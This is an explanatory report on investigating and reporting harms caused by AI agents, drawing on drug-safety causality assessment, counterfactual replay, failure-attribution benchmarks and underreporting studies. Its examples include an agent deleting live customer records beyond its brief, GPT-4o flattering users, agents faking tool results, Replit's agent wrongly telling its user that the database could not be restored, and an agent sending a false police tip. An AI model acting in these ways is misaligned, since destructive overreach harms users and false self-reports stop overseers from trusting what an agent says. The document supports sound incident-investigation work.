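Once investigators have the logs, they still have to explain the harm. Most agent incidents happen only when several conditions occur together, and any of several safeguards could have stopped them. It is therefore usually more useful to ask what would have prevented the harm, and how sure anyone can be of that, than to look for a single cause, as people tend to do.

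### But-for causes, contributing factors and interactions

Suppose a programmer at an online shop asks a coding agent to "clear out the old records". The programmer means a test copy of the customer database, but the scaffolding has also given the agent the login details for the live database. The agent takes "old records" to mean the records of every customer who has not ordered for a year, connects to the live database and deletes them. No part of the system requires the programmer to confirm the deletion.

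A but-for cause is a condition without which the harm would not have happened. The live credentials were a but-for cause, because without them the agent could not have touched the customers' records. The missing confirmation step was also one if the programmer would have clicked "no". The shop's decision to have a customer database counts too. The but-for test therefore produces a long list of causes and does not show which are worth changing.

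The but-for test can also give the wrong answer when something else would have done the same damage. If a faulty clean-up script was due to delete the same records at midnight, the shop would have lost them by morning with or without the agent. The agent's action would then fail the test, even though the agent deleted the records.

A contributing factor only has to make the harm more likely or more severe. With clearer instructions, the agent might still have deleted the records sometimes, but less often. A missing backup would not have affected the agent's behaviour, but it could turn a loss that takes an afternoon to fix into a permanent one.

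Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the other. The vague instruction endangers customers' records only while the agent can reach the live database. Interactions can be hard to spot in advance. Ezell and colleagues describe an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o model flatter its users. OpenAI suspected that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together contributed to the problem.

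### How drug safety judges a single case

Drug safety assessors have worked on a similar problem for decades. When a patient taking three medicines develops a rash, any of the medicines or the patient's existing illness could be responsible. Assessors look first at the timing and then at two tests. In a dechallenge, the patient stops taking one of the medicines to see whether the rash fades. In a rechallenge, the patient takes it again to see whether the rash returns. A rechallenge gives stronger evidence, but doctors seldom try one deliberately after a serious reaction because it could injure the patient again.

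The Naranjo questionnaire turns such evidence into a score, with zero for each "don't know" answer. Naranjo and colleagues published it in *A method for estimating the probability of adverse drug reactions* (1981).

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Have earlier reports established this reaction? | +1 | 0 |
| Did the event follow the drug? | +2 | −1 |
| Did the patient improve after stopping the drug or taking an antidote? | +1 | 0 |
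| Did the reaction return when the patient took the drug again? | +2 | −1 |
| Could another cause alone explain the reaction? | −1 | +2 |
| Did the reaction return with a placebo? | −1 | +1 |
| Did tests find a toxic level of the drug in the body? | +1 | 0 |
| Did the severity change with the dose? | +1 | 0 |
| Had the patient reacted to this or a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 |
| Did objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 |

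A total of 9 or more makes the drug a "definite" cause, 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful".

The other common method, the WHO-UMC system, comes from the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which runs the WHO's drug safety database. Assessors compare the case with written descriptions, rather than adding up points, and choose "certain", "probable", "possible" or "unlikely". "Certain" requires plausible timing, a plausible response to stopping the drug, and no disease or other drug that could explain the event. A case is only "possible" if disease or another drug could also explain it. Two further categories cover cases that need more data and cases that nobody will ever be able to assess.

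Structured questions help assessors agree. Naranjo and colleagues asked two physicians and four pharmacists to judge 63 suspected adverse drug reactions independently. Pairs of assessors agreed on 38% to 63% of cases when they had only definitions of the four categories, and on 83% to 92% when they used the questionnaire. Expert judgement without such a structure can be very inconsistent. In *Agreement of expert judgment in causality assessment of adverse drug reactions* (2005), Arimone and colleagues reported a kappa of about 0.2 among five senior experts, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

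But everyone who uses the questionnaire applies the same weights, so their answers can be consistent and still wrong. Belhekar, Taur and Munshi (2014) compared the Naranjo and WHO-UMC methods on hundreds of suspected reactions and found poor agreement between them. The questionnaire also considers one drug at a time. If two drugs caused a rash only in combination, each could score as "probable" without any sign in the result that they had acted together. This problem would arise constantly in agent incidents.

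### Replaying the task with one thing changed

Investigators of agent incidents can restore a sealed copy of the system as it was before the harm and rerun the task a hundred times without hurting anybody. They can then change one component and run it another hundred times. This is like stopping and restarting a drug to see whether it caused a reaction, except that doctors have to do that test on the actual patient.

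*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes software for working out which parts contributed to the harm. The software can make the agent decide a step again, force a different action, replace a tool's result, edit the history the agent reads, or switch to another model. It then lets the agent continue and records how often the bad outcome follows. A single replay proves little, because the same agent may behave differently each time.

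Suppose investigators try this on the deleted customer records. These figures are invented.

| Version of the task | Deletions in 100 replays | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 40 | – |
| Live credentials removed | 0 | 40 |
| Confirmation step added | 3 | 37 |
| Newer model used | 9 | 31 |
| Clearer instructions given | 22 | 18 |

The four reductions add up to 126, although there were only 40 deletions, because each deletion is counted once for every change that could have prevented it. The reductions therefore can't be read as shares of responsibility, and the credentials were not 32% responsible just because 40 is 32% of 126. If the investigators had also tested a stricter filter on database commands, every other component's "share" would have fallen, although nothing about the incident had changed.

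The interaction appears here too. Clearer instructions prevented 18 deletions while the agent had the live credentials, but made no difference once those were removed, because no deletions occurred without them.

Shah calculates shares that do add up, using the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages each factor's effect over all combinations of the other factors. If a failure needs two mistakes together, correcting either one prevents it, so each looks fully responsible when tested alone. The Shapley value assigns each mistake half the responsibility. Calculating it exactly for the four changes above would require testing all 16 combinations, or 1,600 replays at 100 per combination, compared with 500 for the table. The shares would also be less useful to the shop, because two changes could each have a half share even though either one alone would prevent the whole failure.

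A change that produces a large reduction isn't necessarily a good remedy. Removing the credentials would also stop the agent from doing legitimate work on the live database, and switching the agent off would score 0 as well. Investigators should therefore record how often the agent still completed its task. The result for the confirmation step depends on how the replay imitates the programmer, and could range from preventing every deletion, if the simulated programmer rejects everything, to preventing none, if it approves everything.

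### What can go wrong with a replay

Even the 0 for removing the credentials is uncertain. If the true rate of deletion were 3%, investigators would see no deletions in 100 replays about one time in twenty. They can rule out a rate of 10% with some confidence, but not a rate of 1% or 2%, which would matter a great deal for an agent that does the task thousands of times a day. Investigators can get better evidence than the replays by checking that no other login gives access to the live database. The gap between 3 deletions and 9 could also be luck, so the table is not enough to conclude that a confirmation step works better than a newer model.

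The developer may also have retired the model. A replay on its successor would show how the successor behaves. In this example, switching models would cut the deletions from 40 to 9 before the investigators had changed anything else, and they might wrongly conclude that the incident was a fluke.

Tools change as well. A website may have new text by the time of the investigation, and investigators must not make a payment service send real money again. Shah's demonstrations therefore use imitation tools, and tools with real side effects are outside the method's scope. The method was also tested on artificial cases with known causes, so its accuracy on real incidents is unknown.

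Randomness also makes it harder to tell which steps contributed to the harm. Shah notes that models running on a company's servers can give different answers to identical inputs, even at the setting meant to minimise variation. Redoing a single step can also mislead investigators, because the agent then makes all its later decisions again too. An early, irrelevant step can look important only because redoing it gave the agent another chance to avoid the real mistake. Shah's solution is to find the last step at which a fresh decision still improves the outcome, because the failure was more or less settled after that point.

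A replay may also differ from the original run without anyone noticing. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) tested this on 24 saved states from a simulated environment. A fixed script chose the actions, so model randomness could not affect the results. When tools failed 5% of the time, the restored copies behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states. At a 20% failure rate, they differed in 20 states.

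Yet the copies always agreed with one another, so an investigator who compared only the copies would have thought the replay was perfect. The saved files left out the system's position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when tools failed. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved that position too, every copy matched the original. The task's final score was the same throughout, and the experiment involved no model, so it does not show how often this fault would mislead a real investigation. But it justifies asking investigators to first replay the task with nothing changed, compare the result with the original log, and report how closely they match. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found several methods that rerun agents to explain failures, but none that reported such a measurement.

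They also warn against editing an agent's history without changing its environment to match. Suppose investigators remove a mistaken command from the agent's record but leave the database damaged. The agent then finds records missing with no explanation, a situation that might never occur in reality. To measure the command's full effect, investigators have to restart from before it ran or repair both the agent's record and the database.

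### Asking software to find the mistake

Replays take a lot of compute, so many researchers have tried giving the trace to a language model and asking it where things went wrong. The main test of this method is Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. For each failure, experts marked the agent responsible and the decisive step, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have led to success.

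*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in which one agent finds a table of film rankings at step 12, another overlooks a film in the table at step 16, and the wrong total appears at step 19. The decisive step is 16. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) says that blaming the last visible error confuses detection with cause.

In the same source's 2025 results, the best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the decisive step in only 14.2%, and some methods did worse than random guessing.

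Newer methods do much better. Deng and colleagues' software first maps how each step used information from earlier ones, then traces the error back through that map. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) put the question directly to several leading models. In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a system on a model's internal signals as it read the traces. The table gives each study's best results. The studies did not use identical sets of traces, so small differences between their results mean little.

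| Study | Traces | Correct agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best method in 2025 | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Deng and colleagues | Who&When, all | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Who&When, short traces | 66.7% | 52.4% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Who&When, long traces | 82.1% | 39.3% |
| Jin and colleagues | Who&When, short traces | – | 45.4% |
| Jin and colleagues | Who&When, long traces | – | 33.3% |
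| Deng and colleagues | Who&When Pro | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| Jin and colleagues | Who&When Pro | – | 91.4% |

Scores on *Who&When Pro* are much higher, but they are weaker evidence of how well these methods would work on real incidents. *Who&When Pro* replays the start of a successful task exactly and then inserts one error, which produced 12,326 failures with a known cause. A real incident may not come from a single error, and its investigators have no known answer to check against. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) reports further gains, but in its main comparisons these were only two to three percentage points over the most accurate rival. Its larger improvement was to cut the text the models had to process by 66% to 90%.

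Faults are harder to trace in long logs. For *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected 50 failures whose records had a median length of 286,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read). They asked models to assign the fault to the model that had attempted the task, the scaffolding, the environment or the grader that scored the task. The models tended to settle early on a plausible explanation and leave much of the record unread.

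Asking Claude Opus 4.8 to reconsider its answer raised its score only from 0.471 to 0.479 out of 1. Telling it to challenge its answer by looking for evidence it had not yet examined raised the score to 0.608. On short traces, where there was little left to read, extra rounds often made the models abandon correct answers. Human investigators can follow much the same approach by reading the logs they have not yet read rather than rethinking the ones they have.

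### When the experts disagree

These accuracy figures assume that the experts' answers are right, but experts often disagree. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three specialists marked every step they thought had contributed to each of 289 failures. Of the marked steps, 56.1% were marked by only one specialist, and just 16.2% by all three. The paper attributes this partly to differing ideas of how the agents should have done the task. A specialist who expected the agents to search the web first will find a different mistake from one who thought writing code was a reasonable start.

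They conclude that benchmarks with one correct answer make models look worse at this work than they are. That is plausible, but it also means a higher score may partly reflect agreement with one group's preferences.

People agree more readily on broader questions. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three annotators who first worked independently had agreement of 0.72 on the responsible agent and 0.64 on the exact step, on another scale where 1 is perfect. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, annotators sorted failures on a software engineering benchmark into broad categories and reached a kappa of 0.929. The best automated system reached 0.833, but weaker models too often attributed failures to a defect in the task when the agent was at fault. Deployers could benefit from that bias, so they should not choose the software that assesses their own incidents.

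Some disagreements come from asking different questions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the earliest point at which a task went off course from the step whose correction would have saved it. In the shop's case, the task might have gone off course when the agent misread "old records", but a correction at any point before the delete command could have saved the data. An incident record should have separate fields for the point of departure and the step to correct. Pustozerova and colleagues add that there may be no single truth about an event involving people and agents, because each may have understood the situation differently.

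Pakhomov and Nijkamp's more basic objection is that reading a finished transcript cannot distinguish a cause from something that merely happened alongside it. This is as true for human readers as for software. Having a model read the trace takes little effort and can help investigators choose which changes to test in a replay, but that reading alone shouldn't raise a factor above "possible".

### Looking beyond the agent

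All the methods described so far start from the trace, so they tend to find causes that appear in it. The trace will show the delete command, but not why the deployer gave a coding agent access to customers' records. Systems-safety methods lead investigators to examine such earlier decisions.

One is the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which comes from aviation. Ezell and colleagues drew on this tradition for their own framework and list its four levels. For the deleted records, investigators might fill them in like this:

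- Unsafe acts: the agent ran the delete command on the live database.
- Preconditions: the instruction was vague, and the agent had the live credentials.
- Unsafe supervision: nobody reviewed the agent's permissions before it started work.
- Organisational influences: the deployer made broad access the default so that new customers could get started quickly.

*A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (Leveson, 2004) explains accidents as failures to control a system rather than as a chain of events. Investigators using this model, called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), draw a diagram of who or what was supposed to control each part of the system and what information came back. They then ask why each control was inadequate.

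In the shop's case, the programmer was supposed to control the agent but may have believed that it could reach only the test copy. If the agent's screen showed the project's name but not which database it was using, nothing would have corrected that belief. An analysis using STAMP would find a problem here even if every component had worked as its maker intended.

HFACS suits routine reports better, because coders can choose from a fixed list and compare hundreds of cases. However, its categories are built around a human crew and supervisors, and Olsen and Shorrock (2010) found that coders using an Australian military version were often inconsistent with one another. STAMP is better at finding interactions between companies, but it takes much more work and requires knowledge of the whole system. A reporting scheme could use a short HFACS-style list for most incidents and keep STAMP for the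 few that justify a full investigation.

Both methods make it harder to stop at "user error". *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error* (Dekker, 2006) argues that human error should be the start of an investigation, not its conclusion, because people's actions usually made sense to them at the time. If the programmer wrote better instructions, there would still be 22 deletions in every 100 replays.

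Blaming "model error" ends inquiries in the same way. The explanation is true of many agent incidents, but its only remedy is to wait for a better model, which in this example would leave 9 deletions. If Replit had accepted that explanation for the loss of SaaStr's data, it would have had no reason to separate development databases from live ones.

Investigators can also make the opposite mistake of attributing every failure to management and procedures. A developer may then never learn that its model often ignores instructions. The replays guard against this because they test the model and its surroundings in the same way.

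### Recording several factors, each with its own grade

An incident record should therefore have room for several factors. For each one, it should give the evidence, a confidence grade, and the party that could change it. The grades can follow the WHO-UMC categories:

- Confirmed: records show that the factor was present, and a replay or an equally direct test shows that it mattered.
- Probable: the evidence favours this factor, but a test is missing or depends on an important assumption.
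- Possible: the factor fits the evidence, but so do other explanations.
- Unlikely: the evidence points away from it.
- Awaiting evidence: somebody has asked for the missing records.
- Cannot be assessed: the necessary records no longer exist or contradict one another.

For the deleted customer records, the entry might look like this.

| Factor | Grade | Evidence | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
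| Agent had live credentials | Confirmed | Scaffolding log; deletions fell from 40 to 0 | Deployer |
| No confirmation step | Probable | Deletions fell to 3, but the replay had to imitate the programmer | Deployer |
| Older model | Confirmed | Deletions fell to 9; the reason is unknown | Developer, deployer |
| Vague instruction | Confirmed | Deletions fell to 22 | User |
| No recent backup | Confirmed, for severity only | The database supplier found no copy to restore | User, tool provider |
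| Nobody reviewed permissions | Awaiting evidence | Investigators have asked for the deployer's change records | Deployer |
| Attacker's hidden instructions | Unlikely | The agent read no outside text | – |

The grade shows confidence, not importance. The vague instruction had a smaller effect than the missing confirmation step, but it has a higher grade because its test needed fewer assumptions. Keeping "unlikely" factors in the record saves the next investigator from starting again and lets someone reopen the question if new evidence appears.

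Two people should grade each serious incident separately and record any disagreement before they discuss it. Before a scheme adopts a set of grades, it should give the same few dozen incidents to several assessors, as Naranjo and colleagues did. If the assessors can't agree whether a factor is "probable" or "possible", the scheme should merge the two grades.

When the record lists many factors, each company could blame the ones that other companies controlled. Naming the party that could change each factor reduces this risk by showing how many factors each party controlled. In the example, the deployer is named for four. The record should not convert the grades into percentages of blame, because the replays don't provide enough evidence for percentages and legal liability is a separate matter.

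Most reports won't justify 500 replays. For a minor incident, one reader can mark a few factors as "possible" in several minutes. If the receiving body later has the incident replayed, it can change the grade while keeping the old grade and its date in the record.

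## Why most harms go unreported: evidence from drug safety

Investigators can explain an incident only if someone tells them about it. Underreporting is the share of reportable events that nobody reports. Nobody appears to have measured it for AI agents, but drug safety researchers have measured it many times and typically find that fewer than one in ten drug reactions reach a regulator.

### Counting the reports that nobody filed

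To measure underreporting, researchers need a second, more thorough count of the same events. They might search hospital records for drug reactions, or follow everyone who takes a new medicine and ask the prescribing doctors what happened. They then check how many of those reactions had also been reported to the national system.

*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 such studies from 12 countries. The median underreporting rate was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%. General practitioners reported serious reactions more often than less serious ones, but still failed to report most of them.

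| Reactions | Studies | Median underreporting |
|---|---|---|
| All reactions, all settings | 37 | 94% |
| All reactions, general practice | 5 | 95% |
| More serious reactions, general practice | 5 | 80% |
| More serious reactions, hospitals | 5 | 95% |
| A particular serious reaction to a particular drug | 19 | 85% |

The reporting rate for a single condition can be much higher or lower. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin peels away. The national monitoring programme had received reports of only 4% of 674 episodes over six years. But at one Australian centre, staff had reported 71.6% of 81 severe skin reactions. Both conditions are very hard for doctors to miss, so noticing a harm is evidently not enough to make people report it.

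Later work has not replaced the 2006 estimate. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) still puts the share of reactions reported at 6% to 10%, relying on papers from 2005 and 2006. For *Why clinicians don't report adverse drug events* (2018), researchers watched clinicians at work for 238 hours. The clinicians investigated 65 suspected drug events and recorded them in patients' charts, but reported none of them to an outside agency.

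The real under-reporting rate may be higher than 94%, because the thorough count misses reactions too. Neither count includes a rash that both the doctor and the researchers failed to connect with a medicine. This problem is likely to be bigger for agents, since a doctor at least knows what the patient was taking, while someone harmed by an agent may not know that one was involved.

### What 30 reports could mean

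Suppose a regulator receives 30 reports of agents paying the wrong account. It estimates the number of wrong payments by dividing 30 by the share that people report.

| Underreporting | Share reported | Events behind 30 reports |
|---|---|---|
| 82% | 18% | About 170 |
| 94% | 6% | 500 |
| 98% | 2% | 1,500 |

The highest figure is nine times the lowest, and half of the drug studies fell outside this range. Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. If the regulator received 60 reports the next year, wrong payments might have doubled, or the share reported might have risen from 6% to 12%. *Why are there deadly drugs?* notes that reports of serious drug reactions to the US regulator rose 2.6-fold between 1998 and 2005, four times faster than outpatient prescriptions. The reports alone can't show how much of that rise came from an increase in harm.

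It is better for each scheme to estimate its own reporting rate than to multiply reports about agents by 17, the multiplier that works for the median drug study. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) did this for two eye medicines by comparing spontaneous reports per 10,000 daily doses sold with the reactions that active surveillance found per 10,000 daily doses used.

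An accounting-software company could do something similar. Suppose its agent makes a million payments a year and customers report 30 that went to the wrong account. The company picks 10,000 payments at random, asks the payees whether the money arrived, and finds five that went to the wrong account. That suggests 500 wrong payments in total, of which customers reported 6%.

Five is a small number, though, so the total could plausibly be anywhere from about 160 to 1,170, which would put the reporting rate between 3% and 19%. A bigger sample would narrow that range. The company has to ask the payees because a payment that used an old account number can look normal in the agent's trace.

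### Why doctors don't report

In 1976 William Inman, a British specialist in drug safety, proposed a list of attitudes that stop doctors from reporting. It became known as the "seven deadly sins", and later researchers extended it well beyond seven. García-Abeijon and colleagues used a longer version to sort the reasons found in 65 studies of health professionals, most of them surveys. The table gives the share of studies that found each reason and the average share of respondents who gave it in those studies.

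| Reason | Studies | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance: not recognising a reaction, not knowing how to report it, or thinking that only serious or unexpected ones count | 86% | 38% |
| Lethargy: lack of time or interest, or forgetting | 85% | 33% |
| Complacency: thinking that a drug's serious reactions are well known before it goes on sale | 46% | 29% |
| Diffidence: fear of looking foolish for reporting a mere suspicion | 45% | 27% |
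| Insecurity: thinking it almost impossible to tell whether the drug was responsible | 34% | 34% |
| No form available | 34% | 37% |
| Fear of a lawsuit | 29% | 20% |
| Indifference: thinking that one case adds nothing to medical knowledge | 28% | 24% |
| Wanting payment | 22% | 22% |
| Not seeing reporting as their job | 18% | 21% |
| No feedback on earlier reports | 9% | 29% |
| Ambition: wanting to publish the cases themselves | 3% | 16% |

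The order of the list is a rough guide at best, because it depends on how many studies found each reason, and that depends partly on the questions in each study. Lack of feedback is near the bottom because only six studies found it, but nearly three in ten respondents in those studies mentioned it.

The best-supported reasons clinicians don't report harms are that they don't know what to report and that reporting takes effort. Both reasons appear in most of the studies, and the ranking of reasons hardly changed when García-Abeijon and colleagues looked only at the higher-quality half of the studies. Clinicians' behavior also fits the reasons they give. The clinicians in *Why clinicians don't report adverse drug events* were short of time, and an outside report would have meant writing up the same event twice.

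There is also good evidence that wanting to be certain stops people from reporting. In northern Portugal, doctors who would report a reaction only if they were sure of the cause were much less likely to have ever filed a report. Indifference predicted non-reporting even more strongly there, so it probably matters more than its place in the table suggests.

Ambition has very little support as a cause of underreporting, and neither age nor sex seems to make much difference. Fear of a lawsuit is harder to judge. It appeared in 29 of the 45 studies in a 2009 review by some of the same researchers, but in only 19 of the 65 in the update. Doctors may have become less afraid, or the difference may be geographic, since the earlier studies were mostly European and the later ones mostly Asian and African. Surveys are also a poor way to detect fear, because a lack of time is easier to admit. None of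 the 65 studies described the people who did not respond.

### Where the comparison with agents breaks down

Some of these reasons apply with little change to harms caused by agents. The bookkeeper may think that a misdirected €4,200 is too small to report, or that the software company must already know about it. A programmer who gave a vague instruction may feel too foolish to report what happened. Once the bank has returned the money, reporting is just one more task. The first notice should therefore say at the top that small losses count and that the reporter doesn't have to be sure an agent was responsible.

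But better wording won't help people who don't know that an agent was involved, such as the timber supplier. Labeling the payments and messages that agents send would do more for them than any improvement to the form.

Fear of blame is probably a bigger obstacle to reporting for deployers than for doctors. A doctor who reports a side effect is usually describing a problem with somebody else's product. A deployer chooses the agent's permissions and often builds its scaffolding, so its report may describe its own mistake. Hospital staff who report their own errors are a closer comparison, and their legal protections matter more here than anything in the drug surveys.

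Affected parties also have to find out where to report. Many health professionals don't know where to send a report, even though their countries have a national reporting system. The supplier would more likely complain to the customer, the bank or the police than to the scheme, so the scheme should collect reports from them, for instance by adding a question to banks' dispute forms about whether an AI agent might have been involved.

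### What got doctors to report more

The best-known success is a trial in northern Portugal, which Figueiras and colleagues (2006) describe in *An educational intervention to improve physician reporting of adverse drug reactions*. It covered every doctor in the region's public health service. The researchers divided the region into 15 areas and offered one-hour training visits to the 1,388 doctors in four of them, but not to the other 5,063 doctors.

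Reporting rose about tenfold (95% confidence interval 4 to 28 times). Reports of serious reactions rose about sixfold and reports of unexpected reactions about thirtyfold, though the thirtyfold figure is very imprecise. The effect was greatest in the first four months and remained statistically significant for a year.

Even after the tenfold increase, doctors in those four areas filed only about one report a year for every ten doctors. Before the visits, they filed 7.6 reports per 1,000 doctors a year, and the training added about 90 per 1,000.

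Later trials found smaller effects. *Improving adverse drug event reporting by healthcare professionals* (Shalviri, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the evidence on training and several other ways to increase reporting.

| Change | Reports compared with usual practice | 95% confidence interval | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training with a reminder card and form | 3.0 times | 1.5 to 5.9 | Five randomised trials; low certainty |
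| Questions about drug reactions on the hospital discharge form | 2.1 times | 1.1 to 3.8 | One randomised trial; low certainty |
| Links in patients' electronic records, or forms in bulletins and prescription pads | 2.0 times | 1.3 to 2.9 | Two studies without control groups; very low certainty |
| A pharmacist on the ward looking for drug events | 11.1 times | 6.2 to 21.4 | One non-randomised study; very low certainty |
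| Payments combined with measures such as fines, training and reminders | 4.3 times | 0.3 to 56.8 | Two studies without control groups; very low certainty |
| A government reporting rule on top of payments and fines | 1.4 times | 0.5 to 3.8 | One study without a control group; very low certainty |

*Educational interventions in pharmacovigilance* (Cervantes-Arellano, Castelán-Martínez and colleagues, 2024) pooled the same five training trials, so it is not independent support, but it shows how quickly the effect fades. The odds of a report were 17 times those in the control group four months after a workshop, 4 times at eight months, and about 3 times at sixteen months. Training by telephone had a clear effect on total reports only at four months.

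Nobody can visit every person who uses an agent, or every supplier who might go unpaid. The nearest equivalents to doctors are people who see many cases, such as a bank's fraud team or the deployer's customer support staff. Training them would be affordable, but it would need repeating at least once a year, and by then the products may have changed enough to make the old examples useless.

Building the report into software people already use is promising, but the evidence for it is weak. *Effectiveness of interventions to improve adverse drug reaction reporting by healthcare professionals* (2020) found that electronic reporting tools had spread over the previous decade, but most of the studies it reviewed were of low quality. The discharge form, the best-tested version, worked by adding the questions to a document hospital staff were already completing.

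This would work better for agents than it does for medicine. When a customer complains, the deployer's support staff already write a ticket, and software could turn it into a first notice with the product version and task identifier filled in. The bookkeeper would only have to confirm it. But the deployer would control the main route for complaints about its own product, so the notice should go to the receiving body at the same time as the deployer, and people should still be able to file one without the deployer's software.

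The largest result in the table came from a different approach, in which a pharmacist joined ward rounds, read patients' charts and interviewed patients. The hospital no longer had to wait for busy staff to remember a form. One non-randomised study can't establish that this always multiplies reports elevenfold, but the result fits what happened in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic found several incidents by searching their old records.

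### Duties on doctors and duties on manufacturers

A law could require people to report, but the only study of a government rule that Shalviri and colleagues included was inconclusive. In a hospital setting in China, doctors could already earn a bonus of 1% of their salary for reporting and be fined twice that amount for failing to. The government then made it compulsory to monitor and report reactions to antimicrobial drugs. After two years, the estimated effect on the number of reports was almost nil, but the uncertainty ranged from a fall of about three-quarters to a fourfold rise.

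In the United States, doctors report voluntarily, but manufacturers must report serious and unexpected reactions that they learn about. A regulator can inspect a few hundred companies far more easily than a million doctors. But a manufacturer knows little about a reaction until a doctor or patient reports it, and it has a financial interest in how its own report describes the event. *Why are there deadly drugs?* refers to documented cases in which manufacturers disguised the nature of the reactions they reported to regulators. One of its examples is dexfenfluramine, a weight-loss drug with a known risk of dangerously high blood pressure in the lungs.

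A reporting duty on developers and deployers would have the same weakness, although they have much better records than a drug company. To help in a case like the Medicare intrusion, it would have to come with a duty to search those records. The receiving body also needs reports from users and affected parties to check the company's version. The drug evidence gives little reason to impose a legal duty on those people as well, and a bookkeeper who fears a fine for reporting late might not report at all.

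### Hearing from the people affected

Many countries let patients report drug reactions themselves. These reports don't depend on a doctor having time to file them or on a company with an interest in describing the reaction favourably, but patients may not connect a symptom with a medicine. Prompting seems to help, as two of three randomised trials in primary care that used questionnaires about drug reactions found a significant rise in reporting.

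A survey of agent users could borrow this method. Asking "Has an AI agent harmed your business?" would probably get few useful answers, because people would have to work out the cause. It would be better to ask whether a payment has gone to the wrong account, whether files have disappeared, or whether someone has received a message that nobody meant to send. Surveying suppliers and other outsiders in the same way would find some harms that users never see.

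### What people notice and monitors miss

Developers and large deployers may still need reports from people even with automatic monitoring. In the cloud-service study by Yan and others (2025) that Sidhu and colleagues cite, monitors caught most of the detected incidents, but people reported 38.3% of them. The figure leaves out incidents that neither people nor monitors noticed.

The share could be quite different for harms from agents. A cloud company has a strong reason to watch for failures in its own service, and a failed request usually produces an error, but an agent's payment to the wrong account may not. Sidhu and colleagues argue that companies may be unable to detect harms spread thinly across many people, in which case discovery depends entirely on those people reporting them.

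For agents in a test environment, automated monitoring is more useful than reports from the public. A security alert flagged the message board used by OpenAI's agents, which no member of the public could have reported, although the responders misjudged the alert. Sidhu and colleagues warn that more alerts take more work to check. A company that makes its monitors more sensitive without adding staff may therefore overlook more problems.

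### Letting agents file reports

Chan and colleagues propose reporting systems that agents can use as well as people. For example, an agent that handles the timber supplier's accounts might notice that the building firm's system shows an invoice as paid although no money has arrived. It could file a report within minutes, with the payment reference attached. Reporting by agents could remove two of the most common reasons people don't report harms, boredom with forms and fear of looking foolish.

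An agent's reports about its own conduct deserve much less trust. Some of the agents in METR's investigation faked tool results, and Replit's agent wrongly told its user that nobody could restore the database. A self-report can be a useful lead, but the lack of one is no evidence that nothing went wrong. A second agent running on the same model may also miss the first agent's error if the same email misleads it.

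Filing a report can also cause harm. The agent that sent the false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police was, in effect, reporting an incident that had not happened. An agent that files reports too readily could also send its user's private emails to a government office. For now, it would be safer to have an agent draft the report and a person approve it, at least when it contains private information or accuses somebody.

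Monitoring agents could also send too many false reports. Suppose they review a million tasks, of which 500 caused harm. They catch 90% of the harmful tasks and wrongly flag only 1% of the rest. The scheme would receive 450 correct reports and nearly 10,000 false ones, so about 4% of its reports would be right. If the agents wrongly flagged one harmless task in 10,000 instead, there would be about 100 false reports, and about 82% of all reports would be right. The receiving body should ask for a system's false-positive rate before accepting automatic reports from it.

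Drug safety offers little guidance on false reports. Shalviri and colleagues made these one of their two main outcomes, but none of the 15 studies they reviewed had counted them. They warn that rewards in particular could encourage false reports. The AI Incident Database ranks its contributors on a public leaderboard to attract more submissions. This is harmless as long as contributors submit news stories that editors can check, but a leaderboard would be a bad idea in a system where one person could run a thousand agents.

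Chan and colleagues point out that anonymity lets someone create many fake identities to undermine a network. A scheme could therefore accept automatic reports only from agents linked to a known person or company, and limit how many each one may send. It should also queue and count automatic reports separately from the rest. Otherwise the supplier's seven answers could sit unread behind 10,000 false alarms, and the number of reports would jump whenever a large company switched on a new monitor.

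## Collecting near misses: evidence from hospitals

If software files reports automatically, many will describe near misses, such as a payment that a filter blocks or that a bookkeeper rejects after spotting a strange account number. Many hospitals have asked staff to report such events for more than twenty years. Their experience offers useful lessons about how to collect reports, but little evidence that collecting them makes patients safer.

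### Why collect events that hurt nobody

Barach and Small examined 25 reporting systems outside medicine, in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and steel, and interviewed people who designed or ran them. In *Reporting and preventing medical mishaps* (2000), they argue that hospitals should collect reports of near misses as well as harmful events. Near misses happen 3 to 300 times as often, which gives analysts enough cases to find patterns. People also have less to fear from describing an event that injured nobody, and investigators are less prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to think a bad outcome was obvious all along.

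Near misses can also show what stopped the harm. Suppose the bookkeeper caught the wrong account number only because the right one was on a sticky note beside the screen. The deployer would learn that its approval screen doesn't help people compare accounts, which it might never learn from a payment that went wrong.

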